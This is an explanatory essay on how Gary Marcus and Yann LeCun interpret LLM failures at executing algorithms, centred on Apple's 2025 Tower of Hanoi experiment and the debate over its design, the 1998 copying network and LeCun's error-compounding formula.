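# How Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun read algorithm-execution failures as limits of large language models

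## The Apple experiment with the Tower of Hanoi

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and used to generate text. LLMs can explain how to multiply two long numbers and can write a program that does it, but they have often got the product wrong when working it out digit by digit. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both take such failures as evidence of a limit in the technology itself. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that neural networks do not generalize reliably beyond the kind of data they were trained on. LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a model that writes its answer one piece at a time accumulates errors as the answer gets longer. The most disputed recent evidence is an experiment that Apple researchers published in June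 2025, in which leading models of the day failed at the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle with pegs and discs.

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. Its generation is autoregressive, which means it writes one token at a time and chooses each based on all the text before it. It cannot erase a token, but it can write a correction later. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often called its "thinking", before it answers. These steps count toward the limit on how many tokens the model can write. Algorithm execution means carrying out every step of a known procedure correctly, which is different from describing the procedure or writing code for it. Much of the disagreement over Apple's experiment comes from people treating these abilities as the same.

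Researchers were studying such failures before reasoning models existed. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked LLMs to multiply multi-digit numbers and found that accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew. They offered two explanations. The first was that models rely on pattern matching, reproducing fragments of calculations from their training data, so they do well only on problems that resemble earlier ones. The second was that errors spread, because long multiplication uses each partial result in later steps, and a single wrong digit near the start makes the final product wrong. Marcus's argument resembles the first explanation, and LeCun's resembles the second.

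### The puzzle

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, which starts on the left peg with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the right peg, one disc at a time, taking only the top disc from a peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, seven moves are enough:

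1. Disc 1 from left to right
2. Disc 2 from left to middle
3. Disc 1 from right to middle
4. Disc 3 from left to right
5. Disc 1 from middle to left
6. Disc 2 from middle to right
7. Disc 1 from left to right

The first three moves put the two smaller discs on the middle peg. The fourth moves the largest disc to the far peg, and the remaining moves put the smaller discs back on top of it. The same plan works for a stack of any height, because anyone who can move a stack of n − 1 discs can move a stack of n by moving the smaller discs twice, once off the largest disc and once back onto it.

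The plan also gives the number of moves. Let M(n) be the fewest moves needed to shift n discs. The largest disc cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg, which takes at least M(n − 1) moves. The largest disc then needs one move, and the others need at least M(n − 1) more to get back on top of it. So M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1), so M(n) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with every extra disc. Hence M(n) = 2^n − 1. Seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. No single move is hard to find for someone who knows the procedure, but it is hard to keep one's place in such a long list of moves.

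### What Apple's team did and found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, preferred puzzles to standard mathematics tests because models may have seen the test questions during training, and because adding pieces, such as discs, makes a puzzle harder without changing its rules. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

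The experiment mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. The models could not use tools such as a code interpreter. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The Tower of Hanoi prompt included the three-disc solution given above as an example. A simulator then ran the model's list of moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a legal solution longer than the minimum would have passed.

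On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or near it. Claude with thinking was almost perfect on five discs. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus read Apple's plot as showing that it was right less than 80% of the time at seven discs and almost never at eight. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, but collapsed at nine. Apple's team also searched Claude's thinking for candidate solutions, and almost none were correct from eight discs upward, so the model was not finding the answer and then miscopying it.

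The models did more thinking as the puzzle grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to do less, even though most of their token budget was still unused. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that these models can gain only so much from extra room to think.

They also ran a version with pseudocode for the recursive procedure in the prompt, and the models collapsed at roughly the same size as before. In a message that Marcus published, Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, stressed that the model only had to follow the steps, and that having them did not help. This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models very probably knew the procedure already. Apple's team replied to this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where pseudocode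 did not help either. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search, in which the solver tries possible moves in turn and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to explore many lines of play. The Hanoi version is therefore the better test, and it supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the models failed at carrying out the procedure, not at discovering it.

### The dispute over the design

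The most common objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that spread widely online, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, so a model with a limit of 64,000 must fail at thirteen however well it reasons. Apple's team had originally tested more than twelve discs, but removed those cases from the revised paper. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, agreed that Apple's team should have dealt with the limit. He argued that the main result still holds because the models already failed at eight discs, where the list of 255 moves would take only about 2,550 tokens. Apple's team says the same, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

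An earlier version of Lawsen's comment avoided this problem by assuming that models write out a full list of moves at every step of their thinking. The number of tokens needed would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven discs, almost exactly where the models start to fail. Readers pointed out that models do not work like that on large puzzles, and Lawsen dropped the assumption.

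A better objection is that some models didn't work through the longer puzzles. People who re-ran Apple's prompts found that, from nine discs upward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to remark on the length of the task, give the correct general procedure, and then write a wrong list of moves without working through it. Lawsen quotes an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". This is a plausible explanation of the fall in thinking tokens, and a more ordinary one than a limit on reasoning, because a model that skips the working writes less of it. It also means that we can learn little from the zero scores at ten or twelve discs about how far the models could have got. It accounts less well for the failures at eight discs, where Apple's simulator usually found an illegal move long before the end of the list. A model that writes out a wrong list has made a mistake, whether or not it reasoned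 beforehand.

The critics were right about River Crossing. Apple's team had used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, and with that boat no solution exists for six or more pairs of actors and agents. Lawsen pointed this out and noted that the models had received a score of zero for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In the revised paper, Apple's team keeps to fewer than six pairs but describes the problem as a change in the puzzle's dynamics and does not quite call it an error. The team adds that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which takes eleven crossings, and the correction does not affect that result. Lawsen had a smaller complaint about Blocks World. Apple's team had asked for the shortest solution in the prompt, which is much harder to find than just any solution, while the simulator accepted both. The revised prompt drops that requirement.

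Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, although Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for firm statistics. The result is believable, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard teaching examples, and the computer carries out the steps when a model writes one. The test therefore shows that the models could state the procedure, but not whether they could execute it. Marcus and his critics disagree about whether a system that can write such a program also needs to work through the moves itself.

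Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and the news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Lawsen's explanation that the satire was supposed to be obvious, but a researcher in the field then remarked that conference submissions are regularly about this good. The comment contained real blunders. It gave five tokens per move where its formulas used ten, and its reference for Apple's paper carries the identifier of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke". That description is fair, but the comment's point about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's team acted on it.

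In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran new experiments to separate the explanations, which most participants in the dispute had not done. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and began each new prompt from the position the previous moves had reached, so no single reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of it took turns and shared a record of the moves, they did worse and had trouble from four discs onward. In most of those trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

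This is the strongest evidence that the length of the answer was not the whole problem, but it is not conclusive. A model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out from the position alone what stage the procedure has reached. That is a somewhat different task from carrying out the procedure from the beginning, and may be harder. The experiment also covers only one model.

The results supported Apple's account of the Tower of Hanoi but contradicted its account of River Crossing, in which more pairs meant more difficulty. Once the researchers restricted the test to River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take nearly 200 crossings but follow a simple routine, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other pairs over one by one. Gemini also had little difficulty with the two-person boat,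 which Apple's team used for three pairs. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where solutions are much shorter but very few sequences work.

### Later models

There is little evidence on newer models working without tools. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested models on arithmetic, the Tower of Hanoi and other repetitive tasks on a far larger scale than Apple, with about 200,000 prompts in all. They also found that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi falls as the number of moves grows, but they attribute this to small errors that accumulate and reject the idea that reasoning collapses. But they tested Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which belong to the same generation as the models Apple tested.

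In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including some more recent ones. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth level, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro was among those that failed. I would not give this result much weight, because their definition of collapse includes answers that were incomplete or that the checking program could not read. It therefore mixes wrong moves with the old problem of running out of output space.

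Neither study covers models from the second half of 2026, so the failure at eight discs is a finding about 2025 models and does not establish a current limit. The long multiplication results in *Faith and Fate* do not establish one either, because they come from models that predate reasoning models.

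## Marcus's argument that networks fail outside their training data

Marcus first made this argument about the much smaller networks that psychologists in the 1990s used to model how people learn language. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the popular networks of the time could not apply a learned rule to new cases, as people can. The clearest example was a test in which a network only had to copy its input.

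### The copying test

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. Marcus's network had ten input units, ten output units and a layer of ten "hidden" units in between. It had to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using one input unit and one output unit for each digit. It mastered the task when the training examples included all 1,024 possible numbers. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary. When the input was all ones, the network copied the first nine digits and gave 0 for the last. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the speed of learning or the order of the examples made no difference.

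The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting weights. For a connection from unit a to output unit j, the adjustment is:

change in weight = learning rate × (target for j − output of j) × output of j × (1 − output of j) × activity of a

When unit a is at 0, the product is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The formula for connections further back has a different error term, but it also multiplies by the activity of the sending unit. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so its connections keep their initial random weights, and the network learns nothing about what a 1 in that place means.

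The last output unit has a target of 0 every time. Suppose its output starts at 0.5. The three middle terms come to (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, which lowers the weight of every active connection into the unit. Training continues to lower these weights until the unit outputs roughly 0 for every input. The other nine output units learn to copy their digits, but this doesn't help the last unit, because the formula for unit j contains no other unit's target. The output units share the hidden units, but each has to learn its own weights from them separately.

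The rule f(x) = x has a variable. Substituting 1111 for x gives 1111. An ordinary computer's copy instruction works the same way. It treats every digit alike, so it copies a final 1 correctly even if no earlier number ended in 1.

The network's final 0 is a reasonable guess, since no number in the training data ends in 1, and Marcus did not call it a mistake. He objected that people who see the same examples consistently guess differently, and that more examples of the same kind would not help the network. Marcus also tested a network that predicted the next word of a sentence, as LLMs do. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Each word had its own unit, so a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

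Marcus's claim applies only to inputs outside the training space, which he defined as all inputs made up of feature values that occurred in training, even in new combinations. If a network is trained to copy even binary numbers, an even number it has never seen is inside that space, and the network may well copy it correctly. An odd number is outside, because a 1 in the last place never occurred in training. The boundary therefore depends on how the inputs are encoded. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) examines a related task, recognizing whether two items are identical. It proves that a broad class of learners cannot generalize to new items when each item has its own unit. In experiments with encodings that spread each item over several units, networks partly succeeded.

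An LLM breaks an invented word like "blicket" into tokens that appeared many times in its training data. Its architecture, the transformer, can also copy a token from earlier in the text to the output. The 1998 proof covers neither feature, so it does not show that LLMs cannot copy or follow rules. Marcus acknowledged in the paper that a network built to manipulate symbols might not have this limit.

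### From infants to deep learning

The copying test is a weak criticism of networks as models of the mind if people do not generalize freely either. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus (2003) describes a 1999 experiment that tested whether infants generalize this way. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard sentences made entirely of new words, and they paid attention for longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe", than when it stayed the same, as in "wo fe wo". Marcus concluded that the infants had learned an abstract pattern. The psychologists McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants might have picked up statistical regularities in the sounds, and that the findings did not count as evidence of rules.

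The book is also more favourable to neural networks than Marcus's reputation might suggest. Marcus points out that a network whose single input unit represents an entire number, rather than one digit, can copy any number if its one connection has a weight of 1, and double any number if the weight is 2. Such a network carries out a rule with a variable. Marcus is therefore arguing against the idea that networks without any machinery for variables can explain how people generalize, not against neural networks in general. The reception was still hostile. Marcus recalls that one reviewer of the early work called it a "terrorist attack on connectionism", the neural-network school in psychology.

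When large networks began to succeed at recognizing images and speech, Marcus applied the argument to them. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he argued that networks are good only at interpolation, which means filling in between known examples, and not at extrapolation, which means going beyond them. He cited a system that had learned the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. He also cited sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. Their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a single irrelevant sentence. Marcus concluded that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, must be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he used the argument against scaling, the idea that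 bigger models and more data would be enough.

In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus takes falling accuracy on larger multiplication problems as a sign that a model lacks an abstract procedure, since a calculator would score 100% on all of them. His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In the same essay, he calls it "likely a necessary condition for going forward".

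In 1998 Marcus derived a limit from the equations of particular networks, but in his later essays he inferred one from a pattern of test results. "Outside the training data" first meant containing a feature value that never occurred in training, and later came to mean unlike the training examples in some important way. The looser claim applies to many more systems, but it is unproven and only as strong as the tests.

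### The 2025 essay

*A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the essay on Apple's experiment that Marcus published in June 2025, contains roughly this argument:

1. Neural networks can generalize within their training distribution, the range and frequency of examples they were trained on, but tend to break down outside it.
2. Even reasoning models still break down in this way, on problems as well known as the Tower of Hanoi. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, solved that puzzle with AI in 1957, and code for it is freely available online.
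3. AGI would have to handle such problems reliably.
4. So LLMs are not a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good.

The essay also concludes, more modestly, that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms where good ones exist. Apple's results support this well. The conclusion about AGI needs all three premises, but this one does not depend on the first, because someone who needs 255 correct moves can't use a solution with a wrong move, whatever caused the error.

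The essay makes several concessions, so the question mark in its title is appropriate. Marcus grants that many people also fail with eight discs, and calls this a weakness in the argument, but not a fatal one. He expects LLMs to remain useful for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing, and says that other forms of deep learning may eventually thrive. The essay also quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and another long-standing critic of LLM reasoning. Kambhampati thinks reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches, which is good enough for some uses.

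Many readers replied that a bigger model might do better. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus agrees, but says that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that solves the puzzle with six discs seems to have mastered it, and then fails at eight, so users would have to test every task at every size. This is a good reason not to rely on an untested model, but it does not show that any particular size is out of reach. Marcus adds that a bigger model may improve because it is really better or because its makers trained it on that kind of problem, and that outsiders cannot know which. This is true, but Marcus could use it to explain away almost any success.

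Marcus answers the objection that everyone already knew these models generalize poorly by asking, "But then why do we think these models are the royal road to AGI?" This is an effective reply to anyone who accepts that the models generalize poorly and still expects LLMs to lead to AGI, but not to someone who accepts only that they make mistakes in long calculations.

### Longer or unfamiliar?

The second premise is true only if an eight-disc puzzle lies outside the training distribution. Under the 1998 definition, it almost certainly does not, because the rules are the same as for three discs and the numbers 1 to 8 and the names of the pegs appear many times in an LLM's training data. Under the looser definition, it may, since complete lists of 255 moves are presumably rarer on the web than lists of seven. But even if every step is familiar, a model could fail because a longer list gives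 it more chances to make a mistake.

The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire solution for ten, because the ten smallest discs have to reach the right peg before disc 11 can move to the middle one. The first 1,023 moves are identical. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve. It failed at moves it had got right in the smaller puzzle, so the moves themselves were not unfamiliar. A program following a rule would have made the same moves both times, which supports Marcus's view that the model was not reliably following one. However, Claude often skipped the working on towers this tall, which would also make its errors erratic.

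The comparison with River Crossing is better evidence that familiarity matters. Claude could reliably make the 31 moves for five discs in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed at the 11 crossings for three pairs in River Crossing, typically going wrong after about four. If only length mattered, River Crossing would have been easier. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had seldom seen them in training.

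Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who re-ran part of Apple's experiment, offered a simpler explanation. The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed procedure that gives every next move, while River Crossing requires a search through possible crossings. Chan also found that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, under the puzzle's older names, "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". Apple's team answers the point about search by noting that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than an eight-disc tower. But a solver who knows the Hanoi procedure doesn't need to search, so Chan's explanation seems better.

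Chan did find some support for Marcus, however. The models seemed to do much better at River Crossing when the prompt used one of the older names, and they sometimes gave a correct answer that their own working had not reached. This looks like recall of a memorized solution. But memorization can hardly explain how Gemini solved 100-pair puzzles in tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, because few worked solutions of that size are likely to exist. Gemini had probably found the routine and kept repeating it, which is the kind of generalization that Marcus says is unreliable. These results suggest that models use both memorized solutions and procedures that carry over to new sizes, and that it is difficult to tell from their output which one they are using.

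The secrecy of the training data makes it harder to tell which problems fall outside the training distribution. Shojaee and colleagues say that we cannot easily judge which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing what it was trained on. The argument therefore risks becoming circular, because a critic can say that a problem was outside the distribution if the model fails and inside it if the model succeeds. To test the claim properly, researchers need to decide what counts as outside before they see the results, as Marcus did in 1998 by leaving odd numbers out of the training data.

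### Chan's reply on generalization

Chan mainly objected to inferring a fundamental limit from a failed puzzle. Chan argued that people have been announcing such limits for about 60 years, usually by admitting that networks do impressive things, showing that a network fails in a toy setting, and concluding that the impressive things are an illusion. In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but networks with more layers can compute it. Marcus's early results also concerned simple, fully connected networks, and the field later moved to other designs.

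This history is a weaker argument than it looks, because Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer networks, and researchers got past the limit by changing the design, as Marcus recommends. But it shows that a correct result about one kind of network is a poor guide to what later networks can do.

Chan also rejected the idea that a system either reasons or merely memorizes. People catch balls without solving the equations of motion, and most mathematicians rely on intuition more than on formal proof. A learner may begin by memorizing examples, then learn shallow rules of thumb, and finally learn deeper ones that apply widely. On this view, all limited reasoners rely on learned shortcuts, and what matters is how far those shortcuts carry over to problems we care about, which a puzzle with an exact algorithm does little to test.

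Chan accepted that LLMs might never carry out thousands of steps by hand without an error, but said this is very different from being unable to reason. Chan could not write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a slip either, and would write a program instead, as the models do. Training may encourage this, because it rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing working code, but seldom for carrying out an algorithm by hand. Chan thought a convincing case for a fundamental limit would need either a proof that applies to current models or a strong trend in the evidence, along with a reason to expect that further research won't remove the limit.

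Marcus partly answers the complaint about toy examples. He concedes that Apple used only four puzzles and that at least one is imperfect, but says that dozens of other papers point the same way. In work by Tal Linzen of New York University, models handled small artificial grammars and short strings but lost accuracy quickly as these grew. In a Salesforce study, performance was only 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation. These results make it unlikely that the failures are a quirk of one puzzle, but they don't explain why the models fail, since both poor generalization and ordinary slips would make accuracy decline with size. Marcus's point about reliability holds despite Chan's reply, because a user who cannot predict where a model will fail has a problem whether or not we call what it does reasoning. But Marcus has not shown that failing at long procedures makes a model unable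 to reason about other things, and his argument about AGI depends on that.

### The Tufts robot study

In 2026 Marcus found new support in a Tufts University robot experiment whose training data are known. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of system for controlling a simulated robot arm as it played the Tower of Hanoi with numbered blocks on three platforms. One was a vision-language-action (VLA) model called π0, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. The other was a neurosymbolic system, which learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking single blocks, none of them a complete game. From these demonstrations and labels supplied by people, it derived symbolic rules. A conventional planning program then used the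 rules to choose the moves, and small neural networks carried them out.

| Task | Neurosymbolic system | VLA model | VLA model given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Marcus wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the study "very much vindicates the Apple reasoning paper". The three-block result is weak evidence for that. Three-block games were in the VLA model's training data, so its failures there were not failures to go beyond the data. Duggan and colleagues attribute them mainly to poor movement, such as repeatedly missing the target position, rather than to choosing the wrong sequence. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, the robot should finish about 38% of its games (0.87^7).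 The team observed 34%, which fits their explanation. The version with a correct plan did even worse, so a lack of planning cannot have been its problem.

The four-block game is much closer to what Marcus has in mind. It takes 15 moves, and by the same rough calculation, the VLA model would have won about 12% of its games if clumsiness were its only problem, but it won none. The first block goes to the right platform in the three-block game but has to go to the middle one in the four-block game. Both versions of the VLA model appeared to repeat the three-block movements, even the one whose instructions named the middle platform. We know what the training data contained, and the model kept to a familiar pattern when the task required a different one, much like the copying network in 1998.

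The implications for LLMs are less clear. Matthias Scheutz, who led the work, compares VLA models to LLMs in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, because both rely on statistics from large training sets. But π0 is a small model trained to control a robot, and it produces movements without writing out any reasoning. The only model in the study that resembles those Apple tested is OpenAI's GPT-5, which planned moves from pictures and a statement of the rules and did not control the robot. Its plans were optimal in 84% of 50 trials and invalid in the rest, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Duggan and colleagues take these results as evidence that such models are unreliable planners. GPT-5 still did far better than the VLA model, which suggests that we should not read the robot's failures as failures of language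 models in general.

Marcus acknowledges that the neurosymbolic system is purpose-built and that the real goal is a general one. The purpose-built system can show that explicit rules carry over to a larger puzzle after very little training, in this case 34 minutes and about 1% of the energy. Because its only task was stacking blocks, it can't establish that a general model is unable to learn such rules.

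## LeCun's argument that errors compound

The rough sum for the Tufts robot, which multiplied an 87% success rate by itself seven times, has the same form as LeCun's argument against LLMs. LeCun applies it to tokens. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The answer survives its first token with probability 1 − e and its first two with probability (1 − e)². An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability:

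P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves roughly every 70 tokens at this rate, and every 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Better training slows this decline by lowering e, but the chance still falls as answers get longer.

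Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error.

The argument does not require errors to be independent. Without recovery, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the chance of going wrong at token i if every earlier token was right. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If these rates all stay above some fixed level, the product shrinks exponentially as n grows. To avoid this, a model must either make fewer errors as it goes along or be able to repair them.

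### The argument from 2023 to 2026

LeCun presented the formula in New York on 24 March 2023, at a public debate called *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He explained it in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"). He wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would have to make LLMs non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. Miranda traces the argument to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, but quotes no passage from it, so the 2023 slides are a safer source for the formula.

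LeCun repeats the formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, under the statement "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and does not mention independence. It also cites *Faith and Fate*, the study of long multiplication, which connects the argument to algorithm execution.

LeCun was more careful in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back toward the truth. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too numerous and varied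 to cover. His reply concerns unfamiliar questions rather than long answers, and it is close to Marcus's argument about training data.

By September 2025, LeCun had put the assumption on his slide. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that in a talk at New York University that month he gave the formula "assuming independence of errors" and again concluded that fixing the problem requires a major redesign.

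The formula is missing from two more recent accounts of LeCun's views. In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which The Decoder reported, LeCun mainly objected that predicting tokens works for text but not for the continuous physical world. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss three limitations of LLMs: it is impossible to predict every detail of the world, LLMs lack an internal model for planning, and training would have to cover an endless variety of questions. As far as these accounts show, LeCun has not withdrawn the formula, but it is no longer his main objection.

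News coverage of Apple's experiment sometimes mentioned LeCun. The technology site 9to5Mac, for example, cited his long-standing view that AGI will not come from transformers, but reported no comment from him on the experiment. The discussion below, which applies the formula to Apple's results, should therefore not be read as LeCun's own.

### What the formula predicts for the Tower of Hanoi

It makes sense to count each move as one step, because most of its roughly ten tokens are brackets, commas and spaces that the model is unlikely to get wrong. A model has an even chance of solving eight discs, which take 255 moves, if its error rate is about 0.27% per move, or one error in 368 moves. For twenty discs, which take 1,048,575 moves, the rate has to be about 0.00007%, or one error in 1.5 million.

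We can test the formula by estimating the error rate from one puzzle size and predicting the results for others. Marcus read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score at seven discs from Apple's plot as just under 80%, which implies an error rate of about 0.18% per move.

| Discs | Moves | Error rate for an even chance | Predicted success at 0.18% per move | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2.2% | 95% | Almost perfect |
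| 7 | 127 | 0.54% | 80% (used for the estimate) | Just under 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.27% | 64% | Near zero |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.07% | 17% | Near zero |

The prediction for eight discs is badly wrong, and misreading the plot would not explain the gap. Even if Claude had solved seven discs only 60% of the time, the formula would still predict 36% success at eight. For success at eight to fall to 4%, or one attempt in 25, the error rate would have to be about 1.25% per move, seven times the estimate from seven discs.

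A constant error rate also gives the wrong position for the first mistake. At 0.18% per move, the first errors in failed eight-disc attempts would be spread fairly evenly, with an average near move 120. Shojaee and colleagues put the typical first error at about move 40 in one part of their paper and about move 50 in another. An average of 40 would mean an error rate of 2.5%, but at that rate Claude would have solved five discs less than half the time and seven discs about 4% of the time. With ten discs the first error typically came around move 100, which suggests a lower error rate than with eight, so no single value of e fits all these results.

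Apple's team also tested whether the failures came from the randomness with which models choose tokens. A model normally draws each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, but with its "temperature" set to zero it always takes the most probable token. At that setting, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight discs, one fewer than with normal sampling. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that sampling over long sequences was not the main cause of the collapse.

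This rules out the simplest version of the compounding argument, in which the model always gives the correct move the highest probability but random sampling eventually picks a wrong one. Errors could still compound, because the most probable token can be wrong. Repeated attempts at one puzzle also add little evidence, because at temperature zero a model should give nearly the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

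Small errors may still accumulate, as Raju and Netrapalli argue, if the error rate e depends on the puzzle. A taller tower gives the model more discs to track, and Claude tended to skip the working on the tallest ones. But if e can change with the size of the puzzle, we can no longer use the formula to predict where a model will fail.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that errors come in clusters. Suppose a model makes errors on an average of 1% of its steps. If the errors are independent, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If the average is the same but all the errors fall in one attempt out of ten, at 10% of that attempt's steps, it completes 90% of the tasks.

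*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are also concentrated within a text, at a few key tokens. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are difficult, and each has a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct 82% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. This answers LeCun's argument well for ordinary prose, but much less well for the Tower of Hanoi, where every move involves a choice and the number of difficult tokens grows with the number of moves.

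A more serious objection is that models can correct themselves. A commenter on the blog post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* says that written-out reasoning already refutes LeCun, because a model can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The chance of error can then fall as well as rise as the text grows, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits this point to the writer Gwern.

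The same post quotes a commenter called Razied defending LeCun. An LLM learns to continue text written by people, but in a long answer it has to continue its own text. If it wrongly writes during a chess game that the queen has been captured, it has made a kind of mistake that chess books do not contain. It then continues as if the mistake were true, which takes it further from its training data. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of model errors with corrections, probably many times larger than the internet.

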